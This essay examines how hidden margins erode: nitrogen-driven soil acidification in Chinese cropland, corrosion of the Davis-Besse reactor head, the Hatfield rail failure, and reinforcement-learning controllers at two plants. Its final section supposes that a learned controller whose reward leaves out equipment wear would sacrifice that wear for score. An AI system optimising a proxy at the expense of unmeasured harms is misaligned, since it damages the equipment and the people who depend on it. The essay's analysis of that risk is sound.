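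Guo and colleagues found that in four widespread cropping systems, nitrogen cycling released 20 to 221 kmol of hydrogen ions per hectare a year, and crops' uptake of calcium, magnesium and potassium released another 15 to 20 kmol. Acid rain, an obvious possible cause, added only 0.4 to 2.0 kmol.

A single survey can't show a trend, so the gap between surveys delayed the discovery of acidification. *Decadal shifts in soil pH and organic matter differ between land uses* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives enough detail to estimate the delay. It compares government surveys from 1985–90 and 2006–10 in two regions.

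| Region and land use | Mean pH, 1985–90 | Mean pH, 2006–10 | Samples in each survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern dry farmland | 8.15 | 7.82 | 334 and 2,283 |
| Southern paddy fields | 5.81 | 5.19 | 66 and 1,061 |
| Southern dry farmland | 4.71 | 5.11 | 23 and 163 |
| Southern woodland | 4.71 | 5.29 | 301 and 642 |

The estimated fall in pH of 0.33 in the northern farmland had a 95 per cent margin of error of 0.07. If the decline was steady, surveys of the same size five years apart could have detected it. The paddy estimate was less precise because the first survey included only 66 samples, but a nine-year gap would probably have been enough. The twenty-year gap therefore delayed the warning by roughly 10 to 15 years.

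The same table shows why people can disagree about how widespread the change was. Southern dry farmland and woodland became less acid, although the farmland result rests on only 23 early samples. The pH of southern paddy fields fell by 0.62, but the average for the whole southern region rose from 4.90 to 5.26, largely because paddy fields made up a much bigger share of the second survey. Even if pH had not changed under any land use, the different mix of samples would have raised the average to about 5.3. The two surveys also mostly sampled different places, and Sun and colleagues could compare the same locations only for northern dry farmland, where pH had again fallen.

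The change looks smaller by another measure. Xu, Ros and colleagues (2024), in *Major drivers of soil acidification over 30 years*, cite an estimate that the share of cropland with a pH below 6.5 rose from 36 to 43 per cent between the 1980s and the 2010s. Soil pH could still have fallen a lot, because a soil that drops from 5.8 to 5.2 is below 6.5 in both periods.

### Budgets from farm statistics

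Researchers could have looked for the problem without another survey. Since the 1980s, scientists had estimated how fast forest soils were acidifying by adding up the elements that entered and left them. Zhu and colleagues applied this method to the cropland of each mainland province from 1980 to 2010, using fertiliser, manure, harvest and other records. The national averages per hectare were as follows.

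| Each year | 1980 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen entering the soil | 120 kg | 311 kg |
| Nitrogen removed with crops | 51 kg | 108 kg |
| Nitrogen lost by leaching and runoff | 24 kg | 74 kg |
| Hydrogen ions from nitrogen | 4.7 kmol | 8.6 kmol |
| Hydrogen ions from crop removal | 1.2 kmol | 2.3 kmol |
| Hydrogen ions offset by the soil's net loss of calcium, magnesium, potassium and sodium | 2.3 kmol | 6.2 kmol |

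The biggest uncertainty is how much nitrate leached. Zhu and colleagues assumed that half of the nitrogen left after crop removal and ammonia emissions was washed out of the root zone. The last row would reach 4.7 kmol in 2010 if the share was 35 per cent, and 7.8 kmol if it was 65 per cent. The loss rose over the thirty years in every case, so the budget is better evidence of the trend than of the exact loss.

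The budget's national average for nitrogen is less than half the low end of the 20 to 221 kmol range that Guo and colleagues reported, partly because it covers all cropland, including lightly fertilised fields. By the budget's formula, a nitrogen atom can produce at most two hydrogen ions, so 221 kmol would need at least 1,550 kg of nitrogen per hectare, five times the average input. The upper end of Guo's range must therefore reflect exceptionally heavy fertilising.

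According to the budget, acid production from nitrogen peaked at 11.0 kmol in 1996 and levelled off after 2000. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to farmers switching from ammonium fertilisers to urea. But ammonium bicarbonate, one of the main fertilisers that urea replaced, produces the same net acid as urea, because its bicarbonate neutralises one hydrogen ion per nitrogen atom. The switch may therefore have lowered the count of hydrogen ions produced more than it slowed acidification.

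The cause also differs between fields. Xu and colleagues modelled 151 sites in Qiyang, a county in Hunan province where about 90 per cent of the cropland is paddy. Nitrogen was the main source of acid in the drier upland fields. Paddies also acidified substantially through a natural process in which carbonic acid releases hydrogen ions and water carries away bicarbonate with calcium and magnesium. Cutting nitrogen would therefore do less for paddies than for upland fields. The model reconstructs acidification from 1985 onwards, but the researchers calibrated it with soil measurements from 2014 and 2019.

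### Twenty-five years of plots at Qiyang

In *Manure acts as a better fertilizer for increasing crop yields*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2019) report soil acidity and crop yields from 1991 to 2015 in a field experiment at the Qiyang research station in southern China. The soil started at pH 5.70, and each plot grew wheat and maize every year. The fertilised plots in the table below all received 300 kg of nitrogen per hectare a year, but from different sources. "Full mineral fertiliser" means nitrogen with phosphorus and potassium, and the mixed plots got 70 per cent of their nitrogen from pig manure. Yields are for wheat and maize together, in tonnes per hectare a year.

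| Treatment | 1991–2000 | 2001–2005 | 2006–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fertiliser | 0.8 t, pH 5.75 | 0.6 t, pH 5.63 | 0.4 t, pH 5.75 |
| Nitrogen alone | 1.8 t, pH 4.98 | 0.2 t, pH 4.30 | 0 t, pH 4.04 |
| Full mineral fertiliser | 5.5 t, pH 4.90 | 3.8 t, pH 4.59 | 1.7 t, pH 4.35 |
| Manure alone | 4.9 t, pH 6.48 | 5.7 t, pH 6.58 | 5.3 t, pH 6.66 |
| Mineral fertiliser and manure | 6.2 t, pH 6.04 | 8.0 t, pH 5.77 | 6.7 t, pH 5.88 |

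In the first decade, full mineral fertiliser produced slightly more grain than manure alone, though the difference could have been due to chance. An adviser comparing yields would have had no reason to prefer manure. But soil pH under mineral fertiliser already averaged 0.8 below its starting value. Over the following periods, it fell by another 0.55 and the yield fell by 70 per cent. The larger fall in pH preceded the larger fall in yield, as one would expect if aluminium became harmful only in the more acid soil.

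Period averages don't show the exact year in which pH or yield began to fall. Under nitrogen alone, both fell early, and the plots produced nothing after 12 years. *Crop Yield and Soil Responses to Long-Term Fertilization on a Red Soil*, an analysis of the first 15 years, reports that yields in every treatment declined from their initial values. That is hard to reconcile with the higher averages on the manured plots in 2001–2005, but a decline in every treatment suggests that acidity was not the only thing reducing yields early on.

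Nutrients also complicate the comparison, because the plots with nitrogen alone ran short of phosphorus and potassium. The unfertilised plots ran short of them too, but their pH barely changed and they gave 0.4 tonnes when the nitrogen plots gave none. The stronger evidence that acidity reduced the yield comes from the plots with full mineral fertiliser, where the yield collapsed even though available phosphorus and potassium increased. Manure supplies organic matter as well as nutrients, so its advantage can't all be due to pH.

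### Which measurement moves first

A hydrogen-ion budget can give a warning in the first year, because it needs only records of what the farmer applied and harvested and an estimate of leaching. Meng, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Soil pH dynamics and nitrogen transformations under long-term chemical fertilization*, studied four long-term sites and proposed a simpler indicator, leached nitrate as a percentage of the nitrogen removed in the crop. This percentage rose from 46 per cent in 1980 to 68 per cent in 2010 in Zhu and colleagues' national figures.

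A soil's acid budget has to include what neutralises acid as well as what produces it. *Quantification of Anthropogenic Acidification Under Long-term Fertilization in the Upland Red Soil* analysed eight treatments in southern China from 1991 to 2006. Total sources of hydrogen ions were similar across the treatments, at 17.7 to 19.5 kmol per hectare a year, but pH fell by between 0.006 and 0.122 a year. The rate of fall was strongly correlated with net acid, the amount left after subtracting what the system neutralised.

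Exchangeable cations take longer to respond, but they show how much acid the soil can still neutralise. Suppose a hectare of topsoil holds enough exchangeable calcium, magnesium and potassium to offset 140 kmol of hydrogen ions, and loses 6 kmol of that capacity a year. After five years, a soil test would show a loss of more than a fifth. The pH would fall by 0.2 in that time at the fastest average rate in Guo and colleagues' surveys, and by only 0.03 at the slowest. Differences between soil samples could easily hide either change in pH.

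Yield records are the last to show the damage, and they can mislead because farmers may compensate for poor crop response by adding more nitrogen. Zhu and colleagues warn that the extra nitrogen would increase leaching and acidify the soil faster.

### What the nitrogen bought, and what repair costs

The damage from fertiliser has to be weighed against the food it helped to produce. Between 1980 and 2010, China's population grew from 0.99 billion to 1.34 billion, while cereal production rose from 321 to 546 million tonnes a year, or from about 324 to 407 kg per person.

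But much of the later nitrogen added little food. In 1980, farmers harvested about 34 kg of cereal for every kilogram of nitrogen fertiliser. By 2010, they were using 20 million tonnes more nitrogen a year and harvesting 225 million tonnes more cereal. That is 11 kg for each extra kilogram of nitrogen, even if the whole increase was due to nitrogen. Zhu and colleagues cite research suggesting that farmers could use about 40 per cent less nitrogen and grow about 30 per cent more grain if they managed their crops as well as the highest-yielding farms. If so, farmers could have avoided a large part of the acid without growing less food.

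Lime can neutralise acid that has already formed, though soils that still contain plenty of carbonate don't need it. Neutralising 1 kmol of hydrogen ions takes 50 kg of pure calcium carbonate, so offsetting the average loss in 2010 would take about 310 kg per hectare a year. If losses rose steadily from 1980 to 2010, offsetting all thirty years would take about 6.4 tonnes per hectare.

These quantities also give a rough shadow price for fertiliser. Each kilogram of nitrogen from urea that leaches as nitrate leaves behind acid that would take 3.6 kg of lime to neutralise. Adding the cost of that lime to the price of the fertiliser would charge the farmer for acidification in the year it occurs.

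Whether liming pays depends on local prices, and Zhu and colleagues say lime is too scarce and expensive to be practical in some areas. We can roughly estimate what a farmer could afford to spend from the Qiyang yields. By the last decade, plots given full mineral fertiliser were yielding 3.8 tonnes less grain per hectare than in the first. If 310 kg of lime a year had prevented only a tenth of that loss, it would have paid for itself as long as buying and spreading a tonne of lime cost less than about 1.2 tonnes of grain.

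Manure kept the soil productive at Qiyang, but supplying 300 kg of nitrogen took about 60 tonnes of fresh pig manure per hectare every year, three-quarters of it water. The manure also raised available phosphorus from 14 mg per kg of soil to an average of 147 in the last decade. Excess phosphorus can eventually leach into rivers and groundwater, so a farmer who solves the acidity problem this way also has to monitor the slow buildup of phosphorus.

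### Signs of recovery since 2013

Chinese croplands may, on average, have stopped acidifying. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's Cropland Acidification Has Ceased* (2025) describes a Nature Geoscience study that found cropland acidity had stabilised around 2013, although recovery was slow. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier forecast that acidification would cut crop yields by 16 per cent by 2050 even if nitrogen use stopped growing, but the newer finding makes that look too pessimistic.

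A rising pH is better evidence of recovery than a stable one, which can also mean that a very acid soil has begun to neutralise acid by dissolving aluminium. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that the average pH of paddy soils in Jiangxi province rose from 5.20 in 2007–2014 to 5.37 in 2023. At that rate, gaining another half unit would take almost forty years.

*Nation's soil passes 30-year geological 'health check-up'* (Li, 2026, China Daily) reports that a government analysis of more than 500,000 geochemical records from 1995 to 2023 found the land had also become more productive and ecologically resilient. Higher productivity alone would be weak evidence about acidity, since the mineral-fertiliser plots at Qiyang were also productive in their first decade.

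The government began projects to treat acidified farmland in 20 counties in 2023. Xinhua's *China strengthens acidified farmland treatment in food security quest* (September 2026) described a new agriculture ministry document on better fertiliser use, improved farming conditions and soil monitoring. The document focuses on the acid red and yellow soils of the south and the Yangtze region, and on parts of the southwest and northeast. China also plans to add 50 million tonnes of grain production capacity under its 2026–2030 five-year plan. If farmers pursue that target by applying more nitrogen than their crops can use, some of the lime they spread will only neutralise the acid produced by the excess.

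## Safety margins: the Davis-Besse reactor head and the Hatfield rail

Acid soil eventually reduces the harvest and a drained reservoir yields less steam, but a safety margin can run out without affecting output. The wall of a pressure vessel can lose most of its thickness while the plant generates as much electricity as before, until the wall breaks.

By early 2002, the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio had lost almost all of the safety margin in its reactor head, the lid of the reactor. Water circulates through the reactor at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure, carrying a little boric acid that helps control the nuclear reaction. The head is a steel dome 6.63 inches (17 cm) thick. A thin stainless steel lining, called cladding, protects its inner surface from corrosion, but the designers did not rely on the cladding to hold the pressure. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles, each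 about 4 inches wide, pass through the head, and most of them hold the machinery that moves the control rods. The thickness of the steel changed much more slowly than the plant's electrical output.

### The cavity beside nozzle 3

Workers found the damage by accident. Davis-Besse shut down for refuelling on 16 February 2002, and its staff found cracks right through the walls of three nozzles, according to an inspection report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2002). On 5 March, workers were repairing nozzle 3 when their cutting machine unexpectedly turned 15 degrees. The nozzle had tilted against its neighbour because some of the steel that should have held it upright was missing.

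FirstEnergy's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), the owner's analysis of the causes, describes a cavity about 6.6 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide. Roughly 35 lb (16 kg) of steel had corroded away. At the bottom of the cavity, only the cladding, about 0.3 inches thick, was left to hold the pressure, and it had bulged outwards by about an eighth of an inch.

If the cladding had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a study by the investigative office of the US Congress, concludes that the core would probably have melted if the backup safety systems had also failed. FirstEnergy calculated that the head, as workers found it, would not have been expected to fail. But the cavity was still growing, and the plant had run normally until the shutdown.

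### How a harmless leak became a corrosive one

The leak began with a crack in the nozzle. Hot reactor water can slowly crack the nozzles' nickel alloy if the metal is under tension, and welding had left these nozzles under high tension. From inspections, interviews and maintenance records, FirstEnergy estimated that the leak began between 1994 and 1996. If that estimate is right, the crack probably started in about 1990, give or take three years, because such cracks typically grow by about 4 mm a year and the nozzle wall was 16 mm thick.

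Most leaks of this kind do little harm. American plants had found at least 30 leaking nozzles since November 2000, and none had reported corrosion like that at Davis-Besse. A typical leak releases between a millionth and a hundred-thousandth of a gallon a minute. The hot metal turns all the water to steam at once, leaving dry boric acid, which barely corrodes the steel.

A larger leak cools the metal more as its water evaporates. Above a certain rate, the head can no longer boil the water away as fast as it arrives, and concentrated liquid acid stays on the steel. The longest crack in nozzle 3 extended 1.2 inches above the weld, while the longest at similar plants had extended just under an inch. In a simple calculation that treats the nozzle as a plain pipe, the extra length raises the leak from 0.012 to 0.025 gallons a minute. FirstEnergy presents this sequence as a likely explanation,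 not a proven one.

The fastest corrosion seems to have begun around the refuelling shutdown of spring 1998. Over the next four years the cavity grew to a maximum length of about 8 inches, an average of 2 inches a year. If the rate rose steadily from zero to 4 inches a year, the cavity would have been 2 inches long at the next refuelling, in April 2000, and about 4.5 inches long in spring 2001. Almost half of its length would have appeared in the last year.

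In 1993 the group of utilities that owned reactors of this design assumed that a leaking nozzle would remove 1.07 cubic inches of steel a year, so a plant could run for at least six years before breaching the design code. Davis-Besse lost about 125 cubic inches in roughly four years, about 29 times the assumed rate. The estimate was based on a laboratory report, in which NRC inspectors found a warning that the figure might be too low in some cases, because the loss would probably speed up as the corrosion deepened and the wet area grew.

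The 1993 study also assumed that staff would look for leaks on the head at every refuelling, and concluded that a leak was therefore unlikely to go unnoticed for six years. Davis-Besse's managers accepted this conclusion, but in 1994 the plant closed its record of the commitment to inspect, on the grounds that nobody had promised the regulator anything beyond the existing checks for boric acid.

### A leak at a fifth of the limit

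The plant's operating rules permitted no leakage through the pressure boundary, the metal that holds in the reactor water, but allowed less than 1 gallon (3.8 litres) a minute from unidentified sources. Any leak through a cracked nozzle was therefore prohibited, but it counted towards the 1-gallon limit as long as nobody knew the water was coming from a nozzle.

Staff usually measured leakage once a day. They measured the change in water levels in two tanks over one to four hours, corrected for changes in temperature and pressure, and subtracted the leaks they could account for. The results varied by 0.05 to 0.1 gallons a minute from day to day. Averaging 30 readings would reduce that variation to between 0.01 and 0.02 gallons a minute if the errors were independent, so the monthly averages could show fairly small changes.

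Unidentified leakage at Davis-Besse averaged about 0.05 gallons a minute in the operating cycle that ended in 1998. It later rose as high as 0.8 because of leaking safety valves. After the plant repaired the valves in May 1999, leakage settled at 0.15 to 0.25 instead of returning to its earlier level. In October 2001 it rose again by 0.10 to 0.15. FirstEnergy estimates that the cracked nozzles never leaked more than 0.15 to 0.20 gallons a minute, at most a fifth of the limit, and calls leakage "at best a late-term indicator" of a cracked nozzle.

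Tightening the leakage limit might not have helped much. Leaks from flanges, the bolted joints above the nozzles, had raised the total leak rate to 0.3 and 0.4 gallons a minute in earlier cycles without damaging the head. A limit of 0.1 would have shut the plant down for those leaks too. Comparing the total with the plant's earlier level was more informative, particularly after a repair that should have lowered it.

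Visual inspection of the head could detect far smaller leaks. A leak of 0.00001 gallons a minute, a hundred-thousandth of the limit, would leave about 10 cubic inches of boric acid over a two-year fuel cycle. That would be easy to see on a clean head, but the head at Davis-Besse was not clean.

### Rust on the head, in the coolers and in the filters

Boric acid had dripped from leaking flanges onto the reactor head for years. Between 1990 and 1996 the plant fitted better gaskets to all the flanges, and inspectors found none leaking in 1996 and only one in 1998. Yet the deposits on the head kept growing. In 1998 they were rust-brown, which staff attributed to their age. In 2000 inspectors saw "lava-like" red and brown deposits more than an inch thick, and workers needed crowbars to break them up.

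The colour mattered because boric acid is normally white, and the plant's own procedure warned that rust-stained deposits probably meant corrosion. The flanges and their bolts were stainless steel, so a leak there would not usually produce rust.

Other evidence came from the containment building's air coolers. Steam condenses on their cold fins, and boric acid dust in the air sticks to them. Staff cleaned the coolers 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999 and blamed the buildup on leaking safety valves, probably correctly. They had to clean them twice more after repairing the valves, and in July 1999 somebody noted a rust colour in the acid. NRC inspectors learned that staff had put this down to humidity left over from the repairs.

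The filters in the building's radiation monitors were also clogging. Staff normally changed them once a month. In May 1999 the filters began to collect yellow or brown material, and the plant sent some to a laboratory. In November the laboratory reported iron oxide particles so fine that they had probably come from a very small steam leak. By April 2001 a filter lasted about three days, and by November staff were replacing them roughly every other day.

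| Sign | Explanation at the time | Evidence against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rust-brown deposits on the head, 1998 | Old boric acid | The deposits had grown since 1996, when no flanges were leaking |
| Rust-coloured acid on the coolers, July 1999 | Humidity after repairs | Staff had already fixed the valves that caused the earlier fouling |
| Iron oxide in the filters, from May 1999 | Leaking valves, then leaking flanges | Neither explained the iron |
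| Red deposits caked under nozzle 3's flange, April 2000 | A leaking flange | Deposits prevented a full inspection of the flange |
| Coolers fouling again, from June 2000 | Leaking flanges | Staff had just repaired them, and earlier flange leaks had not fouled the coolers |

Many of these explanations began with a real fault, since the valves and some flanges did leak. Staff could therefore attribute each new sign to a known fault, at least until they repaired it. The signs that continued after a repair were the most valuable, because they showed that the known fault was not the whole cause.

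Plant staff also made the signs of corrosion less troublesome. They restored the airflow through the coolers by cleaning them. In 1999 they put large air filters in the building for about two months to remove the dust, and they later moved a monitor's sampling point to a place where its filter lasted slightly longer. These measures compensated for the effects of the corrosion, so the plant could keep running, but they did not stop it.

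One sign of the leak appeared to improve. FirstEnergy lists nine cooler cleanings between June 2000 and May 2001 (the NRC inspectors counted eight) and none from then until the shutdown in February 2002. But the filters were clogging faster than before, and workers later removed about 75 gallons of wet boric acid from the coolers' air duct. A manager who tracked only the cleanings might have wrongly concluded that the leak had stopped.

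The reason the coolers were cleaned less often remains uncertain. As the cavity deepened, the corrosion may have reached the level of the crack, so the escaping water sprayed sideways into the cavity instead of straight up. That could have produced larger particles, which would settle before reaching the coolers. Lower humidity or a lower concentration of boric acid in the reactor water might also have contributed. FirstEnergy treats these explanations as conjecture, so the drop in cleanings is weak evidence about the size of the leak.

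### Why nobody suspected the nozzles

Staff reviewed the deposits, the coolers and the filters separately, although all three pointed to the same cause. Suppose an engineer starts with a 2 per cent chance that a nozzle is leaking, then sees three independent signs, each three times as likely with a leak as without one. One sign raises the chance to about 6 per cent, which an engineer might reasonably set aside, but all three raise it to about 36 per cent. The real signs were not fully independent, because any leak of reactor water would tend to foul both the coolers and the filters, but the iron oxide still needed an explanation.

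FirstEnergy agrees that staff failed to consider the signs together, but is not certain that doing so would have revealed the problem in time to prevent serious damage. The rust in the filters appeared in May 1999, about a year after the fast corrosion seems to have begun. If the corrosion rate rose steadily, the cavity was about half an inch long by then. An inspection of the head that summer would have prevented most of the damage, if the inspectors could have reached the right nozzle.

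The staff also had reasons to think the nozzles were sound. They believed that dry boric acid would not harm a hot head, and that any water would instantly turn to steam. Cracking becomes more likely with age, so they expected it to appear first at Oconee, an older plant of the same design in South Carolina. Studies of metal stress suggested nozzles near the edge of the head would crack before those in the middle.

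A 1992 ranking of which metal was most likely to crack was also misleading. The manufacturer had made Davis-Besse's nozzles from four batches of alloy, and the ranking rated the batch used for nozzles 1 to 5 least likely to crack. By 2002 that batch had produced more leaks than any other at reactors of this design, and all three nozzles that leaked at Davis-Besse came from it. The ranking used the metal's carbon content, heat treatment, temperature and stress. Its developers had acknowledged that their failure models did not match the failures already known.

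The company knew that nozzles might crack, but it did not expect such a large cavity, much as the machine operator who assumed the wrong law of wear did not expect early failure. A score that included the thickness of the steel might have given someone a reason to check it.

The plant also had a warning about boric acid in 1998, when staff discovered that two nuts were missing from a valve because the acid had corroded them. FirstEnergy found that the causes were similar to those of the later damage to the reactor head, but nobody had applied the lesson to the head.

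### Money, time and radiation

The head was hard to inspect because insulation sat only 2 inches above its top. Staff had to push a camera on a pole through small openings at the edge and up over the curve of the dome. In 1998 the camera's view may have led the inspectors to think they had reached the top when they were still one or two nozzles away.

Engineers proposed cutting larger openings in 1990. Managers cancelled the work, judging that cameras were good enough. An engineer proposed it again in 1994, noting that only one other plant of this design still lacked the openings. In March 1995 the manager of plant engineering put off a decision until he had more information on whether the extra assurance was worth $250,000. The company eventually scheduled the job for 2002, then postponed it again.

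The NRC inspectors say that last postponement was part of an effort to meet spending targets for 2001 and 2002 by reducing the number of projects. FirstEnergy says it was planning to replace the whole head at the following refuelling, and that the new one would include the openings. Both accounts may be true. The openings would have been used for only two years if the company then replaced the head, but without them nobody could be sure that the old head would last that long.

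The $250,000 was small compared with the plant's income. The reactor produced 2,772 MW of heat. If a third of that became electricity and sold for $30 per MWh, the plant earned $250,000 in about nine hours.

The length of shutdowns also limited repairs. The plant ranked leaking flanges by severity and fixed only as many as the planned shutdown allowed. In 1991, inspectors found 21 leaking flanges and workers repaired 15. In 1998, staff left a small leak at nozzle 31 unrepaired, and by 2000 steam had cut a groove in that flange and workers had to machine its surface. Leaking flanges gave staff an innocent explanation for the boric acid, though they did not cause the cavity.

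Time pressure was clearest in April 2000, when an engineer fairly new to the plant supervised the cleaning of the reactor head with hot water. He later said he was running out of time because the head was due back on the reactor during the next shift. The shutdown managers agreed to stop the cleaning, and the plant restarted with boric acid still covering the area around the central nozzles. The official record nevertheless stated that workers had removed the deposits and seen no damage.

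Radiation, as well as the schedule, was a reason to stop. The planners had allowed 30 hours of labour and a total dose of 100 millirem, but the job took 282 hours and exposed workers to a total of 1,611 millirem. Continuing would have added to that dose, and the managers doubted that further attempts would succeed. Larger openings, however, would have made the job quicker and so reduced the dose.

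The plant also moved engineering supervisors to other duties during refuelling, so less experienced staff had less supervision at the time when they could inspect the head. FirstEnergy lists this as a contributing cause, along with poor technical standards, weak oversight and a programme for controlling boric acid that staff did not follow. The evidence that schedules and budgets influenced particular decisions is fairly strong, but it doesn't show that managers knew the steel was corroding and chose to keep producing electricity.

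### Seven more weeks of operation

In August 2001, after the Oconee plant found dangerous cracks around some of its nozzles, the regulator asked plants like Davis-Besse to inspect theirs by the end of the year or justify waiting. A thorough inspection required a shutdown. The company asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to shut down for refuelling. After long discussions, the two sides agreed on mid-February.

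The company admitted that boric acid had hidden four central nozzles from view since 1996. Its case relied partly on a calculation that those nozzles fitted the head so tightly that a leak might leave no visible deposit. The calculated overlap between nozzle and head was at most 0.000025 inches. The NRC inspectors pointed out that manufacturing tolerances were more than ten times larger, and called the conclusion unrealistic.

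The regulator had drafted an order to shut the plant but did not issue it. GAO found that the regulator had no guidance for deciding when a plant must shut down, so it used guidance meant for changes to operating licences, and did not always follow that guidance. Consultants hired by GAO said the regulator's estimate of the risk was too low, but even that estimate exceeded the level the regulator generally accepted.

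At 4 inches a year, the highest rate in the earlier estimate, the cavity would have grown about half an inch longer in the 47 days between the end of December and the shutdown. That is a small part of the total, but the acid had already reached the cladding, so further corrosion widened the area where only thin metal held back the pressure.

The regulator's inspectors had seen some of the signs, including boric acid on the head and clogged air monitors, but they did not recognise what these could mean and did not fully report them. The regulator also rated the plant's operator a "good performer" during the years when the head was probably corroding, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Relying on the rating as a proxy for safety made the regulator less likely to discover that the rating was wrong.

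GAO did not assess the company's conduct because federal investigators were still examining what it had known. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements its employees had made to the regulator about the reactor's condition.

### The Hatfield rail

The people responsible for the railway at Hatfield, north of London, knew that the rail was in poor condition, whereas nobody at Davis-Besse knew about the cavity. On 17 October 2000 the rail shattered under an express train travelling at about 115 miles an hour. Four people died and more than 70 were injured.

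The rail at Hatfield broke because of rolling contact fatigue. A train's wheels press on a very small area of rail, and after millions of passes they can produce fine cracks in the rail's surface. Most of these cracks stay shallow, but some turn downwards and grow until the rail breaks. Trains can run on time over a cracked rail until the day it fails, so punctuality doesn't measure how much sound steel is left.

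Railtrack, the private company that owned Britain's main railway network, paid the contractor Balfour Beatty to maintain this stretch of line. They had planned to replace the rail, but the work was late, and trains kept running over the old rail at full speed. A lower speed limit would have reduced the danger in the meantime.

Railtrack had a financial reason to avoid speed restrictions, because it had to compensate train companies for delays that its track caused. A restriction delayed every train, and replacing a rail meant closing the line temporarily.

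It is harder to say how much Railtrack's payments for delays contributed to the accident. The official investigation blamed Balfour Beatty for managing the rail's inspection and maintenance badly, and Railtrack for managing Balfour Beatty's work badly. Such failures could leave a cracked rail in place even if delays cost Railtrack nothing. The payments are a plausible influence, but the incentive alone doesn't prove that they caused the delay in replacing this rail.

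### Searching a whole system for the same fault

After the accident, Railtrack did not know how many other rails were in a similar condition. It imposed more than a thousand emergency speed restrictions while engineers inspected and replaced track, which severely disrupted train services for months. A year later, Railtrack went into administration, a form of insolvency, though it also had other financial problems.

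A simple example shows why missing information led to such extensive speed restrictions. Suppose a network has 1,000 suspect sites, of which 20 are dangerous, and each repair takes two weeks. If the owner knows which 20 are dangerous, it can slow trains only there until the repairs are finished, which adds up to 280 site-days of restrictions. If it does not know, it has to slow trains at all 1,000 sites and inspect them one by one. Teams that clear ten sites a day will need 100 days, which means about 50,000 site-days of restrictions, even before counting the repairs. The track is equally worn in both cases, so nearly all of the restrictions in the second case come from not knowing where the wear is.

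The owner also has to pay that cost all at once, because after a fatal accident it can't safely assume that an uninspected site is sound. Routine inspections could have spread the same work over several years and fitted much of it into quiet hours.

Davis-Besse's owner had to carry out a similar search on a smaller scale. After finding one cavity, it had to look for boric acid damage throughout the containment building, including under the insulation at the bottom of the reactor. The regulator also required other plants to examine their reactor heads more thoroughly. It did not allow Davis-Besse to restart until March 2004, after two years without output. The owner spent much of that time on repairs and on showing that the rest of the plant was safe.

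## Learned controllers in industrial plants and language-model agents in simulations

Staff at Davis-Besse could have inspected the steel under the boric acid, though it was hard to reach, but control software can respond only to the measurements engineers connect to it. This limitation matters more as companies let software adjust valves and temperatures without an operator's approval.

A *learned controller* is software that adjusts a plant in ways it has learned from data or simulations, instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Engineers train many of these controllers by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. They usually do most of the training in a simulator, because a bad adjustment in a real plant could spoil the product or damage equipment.

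### Where wear can enter the training

At each step, the controller reads the plant's state s, such as its temperatures and liquid levels, and chooses an action a, such as a valve setting. The simulator then calculates a reward, r(s, a), and the next state:

next state = f(s, a).

Training changes the controller to increase the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

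Wear can affect the training through f, if the simulated equipment deteriorates, or through r, if the reward includes a penalty for wear. If engineers leave it out of both, a controller that ruins a valve in one year can earn exactly the same total reward as one that makes it last ten. If harder use earns more reward, a learned controller will sacrifice the life of the equipment, just as the optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sacrifices what its score omits. If harder use doesn't earn more, the amount of wear is an accidental result of training, and it may even be lower than under the old controls.

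Simulating the wear may not be enough. Suppose the controller acts once a minute and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward loses half its weight in 69 minutes. A breakdown a month away is 43,200 steps in the future, and its weight is about 10⁻¹⁸⁹ that of an immediate penalty. Engineers would have to raise γ to about 0.999984 to bring that weight up to half. Training would then become much harder, because it would have to identify which of thousands of earlier actions had caused the breakdown. Penalising wear as it occurs avoids the problem, but only if engineers can calculate the wear.

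### Less amine and steam at Fadhili

The acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses a liquid called amine to absorb hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Steam then heats the amine to drive these gases off, and pumps recirculate it. Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese company that supplied the control system, announced that several learned controllers now run this process directly.

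Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator of the plant, checked their reliability, and introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade magazine article, adds that the interlocks stayed fully intact. An interlock automatically stops equipment or blocks an action when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. According to the article, the method needs no predefined model, but the simulator is itself a model of the plant, so the controllers could not learn from it about any kind of wear it left out.

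Yokogawa claims the plant now uses 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power, with steadier operation and far fewer manual adjustments. It calls these initial results from an evaluation that was still under way. The announcement gives operational efficiency as the aim but omits the reward formula, the length of the reporting period and any measurements of wear.

The controllers may well have reduced wear. Engineer Live says that less amine degradation and better thermal stability help lower maintenance and improve long-term reliability, though it gives no figures. The claim is plausible because overheating breaks amine down, and some of the resulting compounds corrode steel.

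The savings could also increase corrosion. "Amine usage" might mean the amount in circulation. If the unit still removes as much acid gas with 10 to 15 per cent less amine, each litre carries 11 to 18 per cent more acid gas, which generally makes the amine more corrosive. Using less steam can also leave more acid gas in the amine after heating. But if "usage" means the amine the plant buys to replace losses, the saving suggests that less of it is breaking down or leaking. Corrosion readings from the same pipes before and after the change would help settle the question.

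### Two valves at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes an older installation of the same algorithm, on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand because the plant's automatic controls could not hold the liquid level steady, keep the product pure and save steam all at once. A learned controller took over the valves for 35 days in early 2022. After a scheduled maintenance shutdown, an improved version started in April 2022, ran for the following year, and was still in use when Yokogawa published its account.

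Yokogawa claims that the controller cut steam use by 40 per cent. The plant kept its safety instruments, and staff can switch the controller off and return to normal control at any time. During the first 35 days, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. The plant's staff say that the operators are now comfortable with it and that it is 100 per cent reliable.

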